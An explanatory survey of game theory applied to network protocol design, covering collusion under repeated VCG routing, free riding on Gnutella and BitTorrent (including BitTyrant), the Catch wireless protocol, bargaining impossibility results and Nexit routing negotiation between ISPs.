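Permanent cooperation is only one of many equilibria. The folk theorem, which game theorists knew informally before anyone published it, says roughly that if players are patient enough and can observe one another's actions, any achievable combination of average payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than they could secure on their own. In the forwarding game without losses, a device can always secure 0 by dropping everything. With b = 5 and c = 1, sufficiently patient devices could therefore settle on any of these patterns:

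| Pattern | Device 1's average payoff | Device 2's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both always forward | 4 | 4 |
| Both forward in every tenth round | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Device 2 always forwards, device 1 in every fourth round | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| Both always drop | 0 | 0 |

In the third pattern, device 2 accepts bad terms because it would get nothing if it refused. The theory rules out only outcomes in which a device would do better on its own. It can explain cooperation, exploitation and the absence of cooperation equally well, so it predicts little unless something else determines which equilibrium the players choose.

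Bauer and colleagues point out that repeated play weakens mechanism design, because if almost any outcome can be an equilibrium over many rounds, it is unclear how much influence the designer's incentives have. The designer may also want to prevent cooperation among the players. In their example, a justice system wants suspects to confess, but suspects who expect to meet again have reason to stay silent.

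### Honest reports over many rounds

*Applying the Repeated Game Framework to Multiparty Networked Applications* (Afergan, 2005) shows how this can happen under the VCG routing scheme of Feigenbaum and colleagues. Suppose providers A and B each have a cost of 1 per packet and compete for traffic to two destinations. The path beyond A costs 1 to the first destination and 10 to the second, while the path beyond B costs 10 to the first and 1 to the second. The sender has one packet for each destination in every round.

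| Reported costs | A's payments | A's profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both report 1 | 10 for the first destination | 9 |
| A and B both report 20 | 29 for the first destination | 28 |
| A reports 1, B reports 20 | 29 for the first, 11 for the second | 38 |

In a single round, A does better to report honestly even if B reports 20, because A then wins both packets. But suppose both providers report 20 until one of them deviates, and report honestly ever after. A now compares a profit of 28 in every round with 38 once and 9 from then on. Reporting 20 is at least as good if

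28/(1 − δ) ≥ 38 + 9δ/(1 − δ),

which requires δ to be at least 10/29, or about 0.34. The providers can keep prices high without the side payments that collusion in a single VCG auction may need, or even an explicit agreement.

The proof that VCG is strategy-proof still holds, but it takes the other reports as given, whereas here B's later reports depend on what A reports now. Honest reporting in every round also remains an equilibrium, so repetition makes high prices possible but not certain.

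### How a protocol's details affect prices

Afergan then asked which features of a routing protocol limit such prices. In his main model, N providers with the same cost offer a route to the same destination. They announce prices in each round, and the cheapest provider carries all the traffic at the price it announced. Providers tied for the lowest price share the traffic equally. If one provider undercuts the rest, the others match its price in the next round.

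Let m be the margin over cost and s the smallest price change that the protocol can express. A provider that undercuts by s gets the whole market for one round and an equal share at the lower margin after that. Nobody gains by undercutting as long as

m/N ≥ (1 − δ)(m − s) + δ(m − s)/N.

The highest margin that satisfies this condition is

m = s · (N − δ(N − 1)) / ((N − 1)(1 − δ)).

| Providers | Smallest price change | δ | Highest stable margin |
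|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.26 |

Here δ depends on how often the protocol lets providers change their prices. If market conditions stay the same for 100 hours on average, hourly updates give a δ of 0.99 and updates every ten hours give 0.9. The slower protocol leads to a much lower margin because an undercutter keeps the whole market for longer before its rivals respond. Afergan compares fast updates to shops that promise to match any competitor's price, which leaves the competitor little reason to cut prices.

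The stable price also depends on the unit used to measure data. If prices are in whole dollars, a provider charging $100 per megabit must cut its price by at least 1% to undercut the others. The equivalent price per megabyte is $800, so the smallest possible cut is only 0.125%. Undercutting then costs the provider less, which makes the stable price lower.

The effect of the update interval persists when providers change prices at different times or punish undercutting more harshly, within limits. It also persists under VCG payments, but finer price steps no longer help in that case, because a provider must lower its report by far more than one step to win another destination.

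These figures are the highest margins that price matching can sustain, and Afergan does not claim that providers will reach them. The model also fixes the amount of traffic, so customers cannot respond to a high price by sending less. Its most useful lesson for designers is that choices they might make for purely technical reasons can affect competition.

### A wireless protocol built for one round

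Bauer and colleagues raise the same problem for a wireless routing protocol that Sheng Zhong and colleagues published in 2005. The protocol uses a VCG-like rule to pay relays based on the power they need to transmit. A sender cannot measure this power alone, because only the receiver can detect which signals were strong enough to arrive. The receiver sometimes gains by misreporting which ones did.

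To prevent this, the sender transmits encrypted test messages at increasing power. The receiver forwards every message it receives to a third party, which decrypts them and works out the power required. Zhong and colleagues proved that following the protocol is a dominant choice in the routing stage, but they analysed only one round. Bauer and colleagues argue that relays that meet repeatedly could tacitly agree to exaggerate their costs, as in Afergan's example, and that the elaborate cryptography may then not be worth the effort.

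However, they do not work out an equilibrium in which this happens. The relays would need to observe enough of one another's behaviour to detect a deviation, and they would have to compete again soon. If devices move around, the same relays may rarely meet twice, which lowers δ and makes such an arrangement harder to sustain.

Repetition can also help the designer. Bauer and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Ehud Kalai and John Ledyard showing that a designer who can run a mechanism repeatedly may learn the players' preferences from their past behaviour and use them to achieve any desired outcome in dominant strategies.

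### Sharing without reciprocity on Gnutella

Early versions of the file-sharing network Gnutella had no reciprocity, so a user who shared nothing could download as easily as anyone else. Because uploading also took up part of a user's connection, one-shot theory predicts that nobody will share. In *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) monitored the network for 24 hours in August 2000 and found that nearly 70% of users shared no files. The top 1% of sharing computers supplied almost half of all responses to searches.

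The prediction that users will not share is right about most of them, but wrong about the 30% who did. Repeated play does not easily explain their sharing either, because someone who uploads a file to a stranger among tens of thousands of users can hardly expect that stranger to return the favour.

Afergan suggests another motive in a model of networks whose users relay a broadcast to one another. If users thought only of the present, they would all connect directly to the source and relay nothing. They may avoid doing so if they fear that overloading the source will shut the network down. But in a network as large as Gnutella, one person's files make almost no difference to its survival. Many people may have kept sharing because it inconvenienced them too little to bother switching it off.

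Two 2005 studies disagreed about whether free riding on Gnutella had increased. *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (Hughes, Coulson and Walkerdine) found that 85% of users shared nothing and described a decline in the network's overall performance. *Characterizing Files in the Modern Gnutella Network* (Zhao, Stutzbach and Rejaie) found that only 15% shared nothing, and attributed the low figure to faster connections and to software vendors who encouraged sharing.

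The gap may be largely due to which computers responded. Zhao and colleagues tried to contact 2.2 million computers in June 2005 but reached only about 410,000, mainly because the others were behind firewalls or had left the network. About 330,000 of those they reached shared files. If none of the computers they could not reach shared files, 85% of all users shared nothing, the same figure that Hughes and colleagues reported. That assumption is extreme, but the crawl cannot rule out widespread free riding.

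Adar and Huberman warned that free riding might cause file-sharing networks such as Gnutella to collapse. But five years later Gnutella had about 2 million simultaneous users, three times as many as a year earlier. *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* concludes from a mathematical model that file-sharing networks can work well despite widespread free riding. Copying a file does not use it up, so a small minority of users can supply many others.

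### BitTorrent's rule

BitTorrent gives its users a direct reason to upload. It divides a file into pieces, and the people downloading the file, called a swarm, exchange pieces with each other. Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2007), in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, describe how a standard program chooses which users to upload to.

1. It gets a list of other members of the swarm from a coordinating server, connects to typically 50 to 100 of them, and learns which pieces they have.
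2. Every ten seconds, it ranks these members by how fast they have recently sent it data.
3. It uploads to the fastest few at equal rates and stops uploading to the others.
4. It also uploads to one or two members chosen at random, whatever they have sent, and regularly replaces them with others.

The random choices let newcomers obtain their first pieces and help users find faster partners. Like forgiveness in the forwarding game, they can start cooperation where there was none. But the rule gives users no reason to keep uploading once they have the whole file, since their partners have nothing left to offer them.

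People usually call this rule tit-for-tat. According to Piatek and colleagues, Dongyu Qiu and R. Srikant showed in 2004 that under tit-for-tat, and for some distributions of connection speeds, users who choose how much to upload reach a Nash equilibrium in which everyone uploads at full capacity. The analysis assumed that users divide their uploads equally among their partners.

Piatek and colleagues doubted that real swarms reach this equilibrium. A very fast user who can upload 6,400 kilobytes a second would transfer more than 4 gigabytes before finding enough partners of similar speed. Most files are smaller than that, so fast users spend much of their time uploading to slow ones.

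### A client that pays no more than it must

The equal division of uploads was the more serious weakness, because most of what fast users sent brought them almost nothing in return. Piatek and colleagues measured the speeds of about 300,000 BitTorrent users in April 2006 and calculated how much a user had to send a partner to get data back. Someone who sent each partner 100 kilobytes a second could cut this to 15 and reduce the chance of a return by only about one percentage point. Cutting from 15 to 10 would reduce that chance by roughly 40%.

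BitTyrant is a program designed to get the most download in return for its upload capacity. For each partner, it estimates the upload rate needed to get data back and the download rate it would get in return. It serves the partners with the highest ratio of download to upload first, until it runs out of capacity. It lowers the upload rate it offers a partner by 10% if the partner has returned data for three rounds, and raises it by 20% if the partner returns nothing.

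Suppose four partners each return 15 kilobytes a second to anyone who sends them at least 10. A standard program that divides 40 kilobytes a second between two of them downloads at 30. BitTyrant divides the same 40 among all four, sending each about 10, and downloads at 60.

Piatek and colleagues ran BitTyrant and an unmodified program at the same time in 114 real swarms, each with an upload limit of 128 kilobytes a second. The median download was 1.72 times as fast with BitTyrant, and a quarter of downloads were at least twice as fast. BitTyrant made little difference in some swarms, probably because few members had the whole file and everyone was waiting for pieces.

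The researchers also tested what would happen if everyone used BitTyrant, on 350 computers in the research network PlanetLab. Downloads became faster overall as long as users still contributed all their capacity, because BitTyrant put fast connections to better use. When fast users instead uploaded only as much as benefited them, the average download time rose from 314 to 733 seconds for a slow user, and from 108 to 190 seconds for a user with an upload capacity of 100 kilobytes a second.

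In these experiments, a user gained by switching to BitTyrant regardless of what others did, but everyone could lose if all users then withheld their spare capacity. BitTorrent's incentives did not remove the dilemma of the forwarding game. Much of the system's speed came from fast users who gave more than the rule required.

### An auction rather than tit-for-tat

David Levin argues in *Systems-Compatible Incentives* (2010), which draws on a 2008 paper he wrote with colleagues, that BitTorrent runs an auction in which peers bid with upload speed, rather than using tit-for-tat. A BitTorrent program compares its partners with one another and rewards the highest bidders, whereas a tit-for-tat player judges each partner by that partner's own behaviour.

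Suppose a program uploads 100 kilobytes a second in four equal parts, three to the partners that send it the most and one to a random member. Four partners send it 30, 20, 12 and 11. The first three get 25 each, so the one sending 30 gets no more than the one sending 12. It could reduce its rate to just above 11 and still get 25, which is the strategy BitTyrant uses. It could do even better by posing as two users who each send 13, since it would then send 26 in total instead of 30 and receive 50 instead of 25.

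Levin proposes dividing the upload capacity in proportion to the bids instead. The four partners would get 41, 27, 16 and 15. If the top bidder reduced its bid from 30 to 12, its share would fall from 41 to 22. A bidder would not gain by posing as several users, since their shares would add up to what one user gets for the same total bid.

Proportional sharing is close to a Nash equilibrium but not exactly one, because a user who knew everyone's capacity and bids could do slightly better with a different allocation. In Levin's simulations, the gain in speed was always well below 1%, which would hardly justify the effort of collecting that information.

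It does not stop every kind of manipulation. Users can still hide some of their pieces, which keeps others interested in trading with them for longer. Levin found that this can speed up a user's download, and that download times rise surprisingly little even if everyone does it.

Users can also abuse the random uploads. Sirivianos, Park and colleagues, in *Free-riding in BitTorrent Networks with the Large View Exploit*, modified a program to connect to as many members of a swarm as possible and upload nothing. In most ordinary public swarms, it downloaded faster than a program that followed the rules. Liogkas, Nelson and colleagues, in *Exploiting BitTorrent For Fun (But Not Profit)*, tested three other tricks and found that selfish users sometimes gained while honest ones lost only a little. Both results fit a system with plenty of spare capacity and few cheats. If most users relied on random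 uploads and uploaded nothing themselves, there would be little to download.

### Why most people kept the standard software

Piatek and colleagues concluded that BitTorrent worked well simply because most people used the software without modifying it. In their 2006 measurements, 82% of users ran Azureus, BitComet or µTorrent.

A median speed-up of 72% is large, so near-rationality is not a convincing explanation if it means ignoring small gains. But more speed does not always mean more utility, since someone who leaves a download running overnight may not care whether it takes two hours or four. Switching to BitTyrant took little effort because it was free and worked with existing swarms, but people first had to hear of it and trust it.

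As with TCP, software makers chose the rules for most users and had less to gain from selfish rules than a single user did. Azureus alone had 47% of users, and they often traded with one another. If it had made them all withhold spare capacity, many of their downloads would have slowed.

In 2005, David Hales and Simon Patarin argued that swarms with many generous members survive while selfish swarms die out, so selfish programs might do little lasting harm. Piatek and colleagues replied that testing this would require someone to release a selfish program, and they made BitTyrant public. Their figures on which programs people used date from before its release, so they measure how widespread the standard software was but not how many people turned down a faster alternative.

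## Two attempts to build working systems from the theory

BitTorrent relied partly on its users' generosity. In *Experiences Applying Game Theory to System Design*, Mahajan, Rodrig and colleagues (2004) describe how they tried to design two systems with game theory and came to rely on similar goodwill. The first system was meant to make wireless devices relay one another's packets, and the second to help neighbouring Internet providers choose better routes.

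### A device that no one needs

In the wireless case, the goal was for every device, wherever it was, to be able to send as much as it could in a fully cooperative network. Suppose device A, at the edge of the network, can reach the Internet only through B, and B only through C. B depends on C to forward its traffic but needs nothing from A.

Under barter, B relays A's packets only if A relays B's in return, which A cannot do. Trades among three or more devices help some other devices, but not one that no others can use as a relay. Even two devices that need each other as relays may not have packets to send at the same time, so packets have to wait.

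With a virtual currency, a device doesn't have to return favours directly to the devices that helped it. Suppose a device earns one credit for each packet it relays and pays one for each relay it uses. A relays no packets, so it earns nothing. Each packet it sends costs two credits because both B and C relay it. If the system gives every device ten credits a minute, A can send at most five packets a minute, even when the network has room for a thousand.

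B, by contrast, accumulates more credits than it needs. If it earns 100 credits a minute and spends 20, it has 4,800 left after an hour, enough for four hours of its own traffic. It can then stop relaying until it runs low, which disconnects A. Credits that buy only packets lose their appeal once a device has plenty, unlike money, which economists usually assume people always want more of. Redistributing the credits only changes how long B relays before it stops.

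A third approach uses reciprocity to make relaying at a certain rate a Nash equilibrium. But B loses nothing if A retaliates.

Mahajan and colleagues then changed their goal from creating cooperation to preserving it. They designed a protocol called Catch for a network in which most devices already cooperate, and tried to prove that cooperation was evolutionarily stable under it, meaning that a few cheats could not prosper and spread. Evolutionary models usually have players meet in pairs, but under Catch all of a cheat's neighbours must act together, because otherwise the cheat sends its traffic through one that does not. A cheat can also make false accusations, and its options depend on the network's layout and traffic. They could not analyse a model with all these details. They could have assumed that Catch detects cheating with some fixed probability, but that was what they wanted to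 prove.

### How Catch works

Mahajan, Rodrig and colleagues, in *Sustaining Cooperation in Multi-Hop Wireless Networks*, point out that B can cheat by dropping A's packets or by hiding its link to A so that nobody asks it to relay them. A has to distinguish cheating from ordinary radio losses and warn C, even though A's only path to C goes through B.

Catch solves both problems with anonymous messages, from which the sender removes its hardware address. B is tested in rounds of one minute:

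1. B announces a new round, and its neighbours A and C act as testers.
2. Each tester listens to find out how many of its data packets B passes on. It also sends B 15 anonymous challenges and counts how many B repeats. B must answer C's challenges to keep its connection, and since it cannot tell them from A's, it has to answer those too. This reveals its link to A.
3. Each tester picks a secret token and anonymously sends B a scrambled version, from which nobody can recover the original. B repeats these messages, so each tester learns how many others there are.
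4. Each tester reports whether B repeated a larger share of its challenges or of its data packets.
5. The testers apply statistical tests to these results. A satisfied tester releases its original token through B, and a dissatisfied one withholds it.
6. If a token is missing, all the testers know that someone has a complaint. After several failed rounds, they all stop relaying B's packets for a fixed period.

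A's complaint is the absence of a message, so B cannot suppress it. B could drop challenges and data at the same rate to look like a device with a bad connection, but it would have to treat C's messages the same way and would damage its own service.

The researchers tested Catch on 15 computers on one floor of an office building. Without it, three free riders increased their own throughput by 400% and reduced everyone else's by 25%. With it, a device that dropped only 10% of its neighbours' packets lost its connection within nine rounds on average. Catch used about 3% of the throughput that honest devices achieved.

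In two five-hour runs with no cheating devices, Catch isolated one honest device by mistake. In simulations, this happened to a given device about once every 18 days, which would mean about one mistake every 29 hours in a network of 15 devices.

The main technical weakness is that B may recognize its neighbours by the strength of their signals. In the test network, a cheat that did this could avoid an average of 54% of its relaying, and could avoid all of it in just under half of the locations. With three such cheats, Catch still reduced the probability that honest devices would lose contact with one another from about 60% to about 10% when only the best links counted.

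### Why C should punish B

Catch also assumes that C will cut B off for mistreating A, even if B serves C well. David Levin, in *Punishment in Selfish Wireless Networks*, objects that this may not be rational. In his model, a connection is worth 2 per round and relaying costs 1. If B and C need each other, each gains 1 per round by cooperating, and C would lose this gain by punishing B for behaviour that doesn't harm C. Other neighbours could punish C for refusing to punish B, but B and C could encrypt their traffic to hide that they are still cooperating.

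Levin proposes that A instead jam the radio channel by flooding it with meaningless packets. This lowers A's payoff by 2 per round but requires no help, and B gets nothing from the network while the jamming lasts. Relaying for everyone can then be an equilibrium, by the folk theorem. The proof assumes that devices care only about their average payoff over an unlimited future, so temporary jamming does not lower A's long-run payoff. Jamming also interrupts every other connection within two hops, and Levin left the design of a practical punishment rule to later work.

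Mahajan and colleagues had stated that they assumed the neighbours' cooperation. But in their paper on Catch they also claim that the protocol makes cooperation evolutionarily stable, which they had been unable to prove. The experiments do not establish this either, because the researchers programmed the honest devices to punish cheats.

### Why providers keep their costs secret

Two large providers often connect in several cities. Each usually hands traffic over at the link nearest to its source, which saves that provider work but may lengthen the whole path. Mahajan and colleagues wanted a procedure for choosing these links jointly. It had to keep costs secret, let providers pursue different goals, allow for different business relationships and ensure that no provider could gain by lying.

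VCG routing makes it safe for a provider to report its true cost within the mechanism, but the disclosure can hurt the provider later. A rival that learns how cheaply the provider carries traffic between San Francisco and Melbourne, and how much it earns from doing so, can build its own link and take the customers. The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy does not include this loss.

The researchers first considered having both providers submit their preference lists at the same time, so that neither could tailor its list to the other's. But providers negotiate repeatedly and their preferences change slowly, so old lists reveal much of the new ones. A provider can also learn about a rival's paths by measuring delays. A model would have to assume how much each side has learned, and nobody could check that assumption.

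They therefore wanted a mechanism in which honesty was the best strategy even for a provider that knew everything about the other provider. This goal conflicted with their wish to let providers agree on any outcome that benefited both.

### The limits of bargaining

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, had proved that a similar conflict is unavoidable in a simpler setting. A seller and a buyer bargain over one object. Each knows its own value for the object and the probability distribution of the other's. The two values are independent, each can lie anywhere in some range, and the ranges overlap. Utility is quasi-linear. No mechanism can then meet all four of these conditions:

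- honest reporting is a Bayesian equilibrium
- neither side expects to lose by taking part
- nobody outside provides a subsidy
- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more

Suppose both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and trade always takes place when it should. A seller with value t then sells with probability 1 − t. If the seller's value were lower by a small amount d, the seller could still report t and would be better off by d(1 − t). To keep reports honest, the seller's expected profit must therefore rise at least this fast as the value falls. A seller with value s must expect at least

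∫ₛ¹ (1 − t) dt = (1 − s)²/2,

which averages 1/6 over all sellers. By symmetry, buyers must also expect 1/6 on average. But trade creates an average gain of only 1/6 in total, so an outsider would have to add another 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the best possible mechanism trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Splitting the difference can achieve this. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In equilibrium both sides shade their prices, and a seller with value s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4.

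| Rule | How often they trade | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade, with a subsidy | 50% | 100% |
| Split the difference | 28% | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | 25% | 75% |

The theorem allows honest bargaining, since the fixed price is strategy-proof, but it shows that honest bargaining without a subsidy misses some worthwhile trades. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, proved that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

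The result also depends on the form of utility. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) showed that efficient trade can be possible when utility is not quasi-linear. A later version includes cases where the two sides are risk-averse enough, or where their wealth strongly enough affects what they will pay.

Providers negotiate over many streams of traffic, often without money, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Mahajan and colleagues expected a similar result to hold but did not prove one.

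### Negotiation without a guarantee of honesty

Faced with this choice, Mahajan, Wetherall and Anderson, in *Negotiation-Based Routing Between Neighboring ISPs*, gave up strategy-proofness. Their scheme, Nexit, works as follows.

1. Each provider rates every possible link for each stream of traffic. The link it would expect to use without negotiation gets 0, and the others get whole numbers from −10 to 10 in the experiments. The ratings do not reveal whether the provider cares about delay, cost or something else.
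2. The providers exchange their ratings.
3. They take turns to propose a link for one stream, typically the one with the highest combined rating. The other provider accepts or refuses.
4. They may revise their ratings as links fill up, and either can stop at any time.

Providers can gain by trading a small loss on one stream for a larger gain on another. Suppose three streams could each move to a different link, with these true ratings:

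| Stream | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | +4 |
| 3 | −1 | +2 |

In a simplified version of the scheme, the providers make every change with a positive combined rating, unless the whole package would leave one of them worse off. If both are honest, they move all three streams, and A gains 1 and B gains 5. If A falsely rates stream 3 at −3, that stream stays where it is, which raises A's gain to 2 and lowers B's to 3. But if A also exaggerates its loss on stream 2 enough to keep that stream in place, only stream 1 is left to move. B refuses that deal, and A gains nothing.

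Mahajan and colleagues simulated Nexit on maps of 65 real provider networks. When providers wanted to shorten paths, negotiation brought each pair's total path length close to the minimum. The reduction was only about 4% for a typical pair, so selfish routing had made paths only slightly longer. About a third of providers would have been worse off under the jointly optimal routing, but none were worse off after negotiating.

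The benefit was larger after a link between two providers failed. In half of these cases, the peak increase in load inside the sending provider's network was more than twice as large under default routing as under optimal routing. Negotiation usually matched the optimum.

The researchers also simulated a provider that knew the other provider's ratings perfectly and distorted its own to get the links it preferred. Cheating reduced both providers' gains, because the honest one stopped negotiating early. But they tested only a few ways to cheat, and the example above shows that a modest lie can succeed. Nexit does guarantee that an honest provider can avoid ending up worse off than without negotiation.

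### Identities, accounts and visible actions

Building the systems exposed further assumptions that cause no problems in theory. Reputation and currency schemes need lasting identities that everyone recognizes, but a wireless device can change its hardware address, and devices out of radio range cannot check that address.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when people can replace their identities for free. In their model, players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. In each round a fraction α of the players leave, and newcomers replace them.

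With permanent identities, everyone can cooperate except when punishing someone who cheated in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round if still there, which has probability 1 − α. Cheating therefore brings no net gain on average if 2(1 − α) ≥ 1, or α ≤ 1/2. If new identities are free, a cheater can return as a newcomer and avoid the punishment.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers have to cooperate with established players who defect against them. Suppose 10% of players are new in each round. A newcomer then meets an established player in 18% of pairings, and their payoffs total 1 instead of 2. This alone reduces the average payoff per player from 1 to 0.91. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium can do much better.

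An entry fee avoids mistreating newcomers but keeps out people who would gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick suggest instead that a trusted issuer give each person one pseudonym per community, without linking it to their real name.

Catch also has this problem, because a cheat that could change its address would avoid punishment. The protocol therefore needs identities that nobody can forge. Mahajan and colleagues suggest using cryptography and charging for new identities, although they originally wanted newcomers to face almost no initial cost.

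Keeping accounts with a virtual currency also adds overhead, because it requires a trusted authority or tamper-proof hardware and payment information in every packet. Catch adds nothing to data packets and shares information only among nearby devices. Low overhead matters because most designers give preventing free riding a lower priority than routing or saving power.

Finally, users cannot always tell what others have done. A radio packet lost by accident can look like one dropped on purpose, and a provider whose partner fails to use an agreed link may not know whether the cause is cheating or a fault. Catch is lenient for this reason, so a device that cheats very little may go unpunished.

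### Preserving cooperation or creating it

Mahajan and colleagues concluded that their original goals were probably impossible, and that they should have used game theory to find this out. They recommended starting from a mostly cooperative system and making cheating harder. In 2013 someone on a mailing list for network researchers asked whether game-theoretic wireless protocols had a practical future. Mahajan (2013) replied, in *Research on game-theoretic protocols for MAC layer in wireless networks*, that the models had not been a productive way to arrive at practical designs, but had helped the group analyse its designs informally.

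This approach needs cooperative users at the start. Mahajan and colleagues argue that early users usually cooperate because they want the system to work, and that free riding spreads later. However, most Gnutella users were sharing nothing within the network's first year, so a protocol that relied on a cooperative majority could have failed there.

In his 2010 thesis, Levin agrees that research on incentives had produced few working systems, but blames mechanisms that assume trusted authorities or complete information. He argues that designers can adapt incentives to what a system already provides. Besides his BitTorrent program, he and his colleagues built PeerWise, in which pairs of users relay each other's traffic when both get faster routes, and Hoodnets, in which people near each other share their mobile connections through auctions. Afergan, in *Designing Networking Protocols Using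 Repeated Games*, likewise considers repeated games a practical design tool, partly because they suit the repeated interactions in networks.

Formal incentives have worked on a large scale in BitTorrent and Ethereum, under conditions that the wireless network lacked. BitTorrent users want pieces of the same file and can measure what each partner sends them. Ethereum users pay with a currency that has value elsewhere, and the protocol collects the fee automatically. In the wireless network, device A has nothing to trade, and B has no reason to collect unlimited credits.

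Between providers, change has been slower. Mahajan, Wetherall and Anderson (2007), in *Mutually Controlled Routing with Independent ISPs*, proposed Wiser, an extension of BGP that gives both providers some control over routes and uses only their existing contracts for payments. Its routes were nearly as efficient as the global optimum, and it needed about as much computation and messaging as BGP. Bush (2013), in *net neutrality and peering wars continue*, quoted another contributor to a network operators' mailing list, who wrote that a few providers compared data on the burden of each other's traffic, but that this was uncommon.

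SCION, a network design that lets users' computers choose among paths their providers have approved, has been in production use since 2017, according to *Enabling Novel Interconnection Agreements* (2021). Its adoption shows that some providers will share control over routes with users, but not whether rival providers would negotiate honestly.
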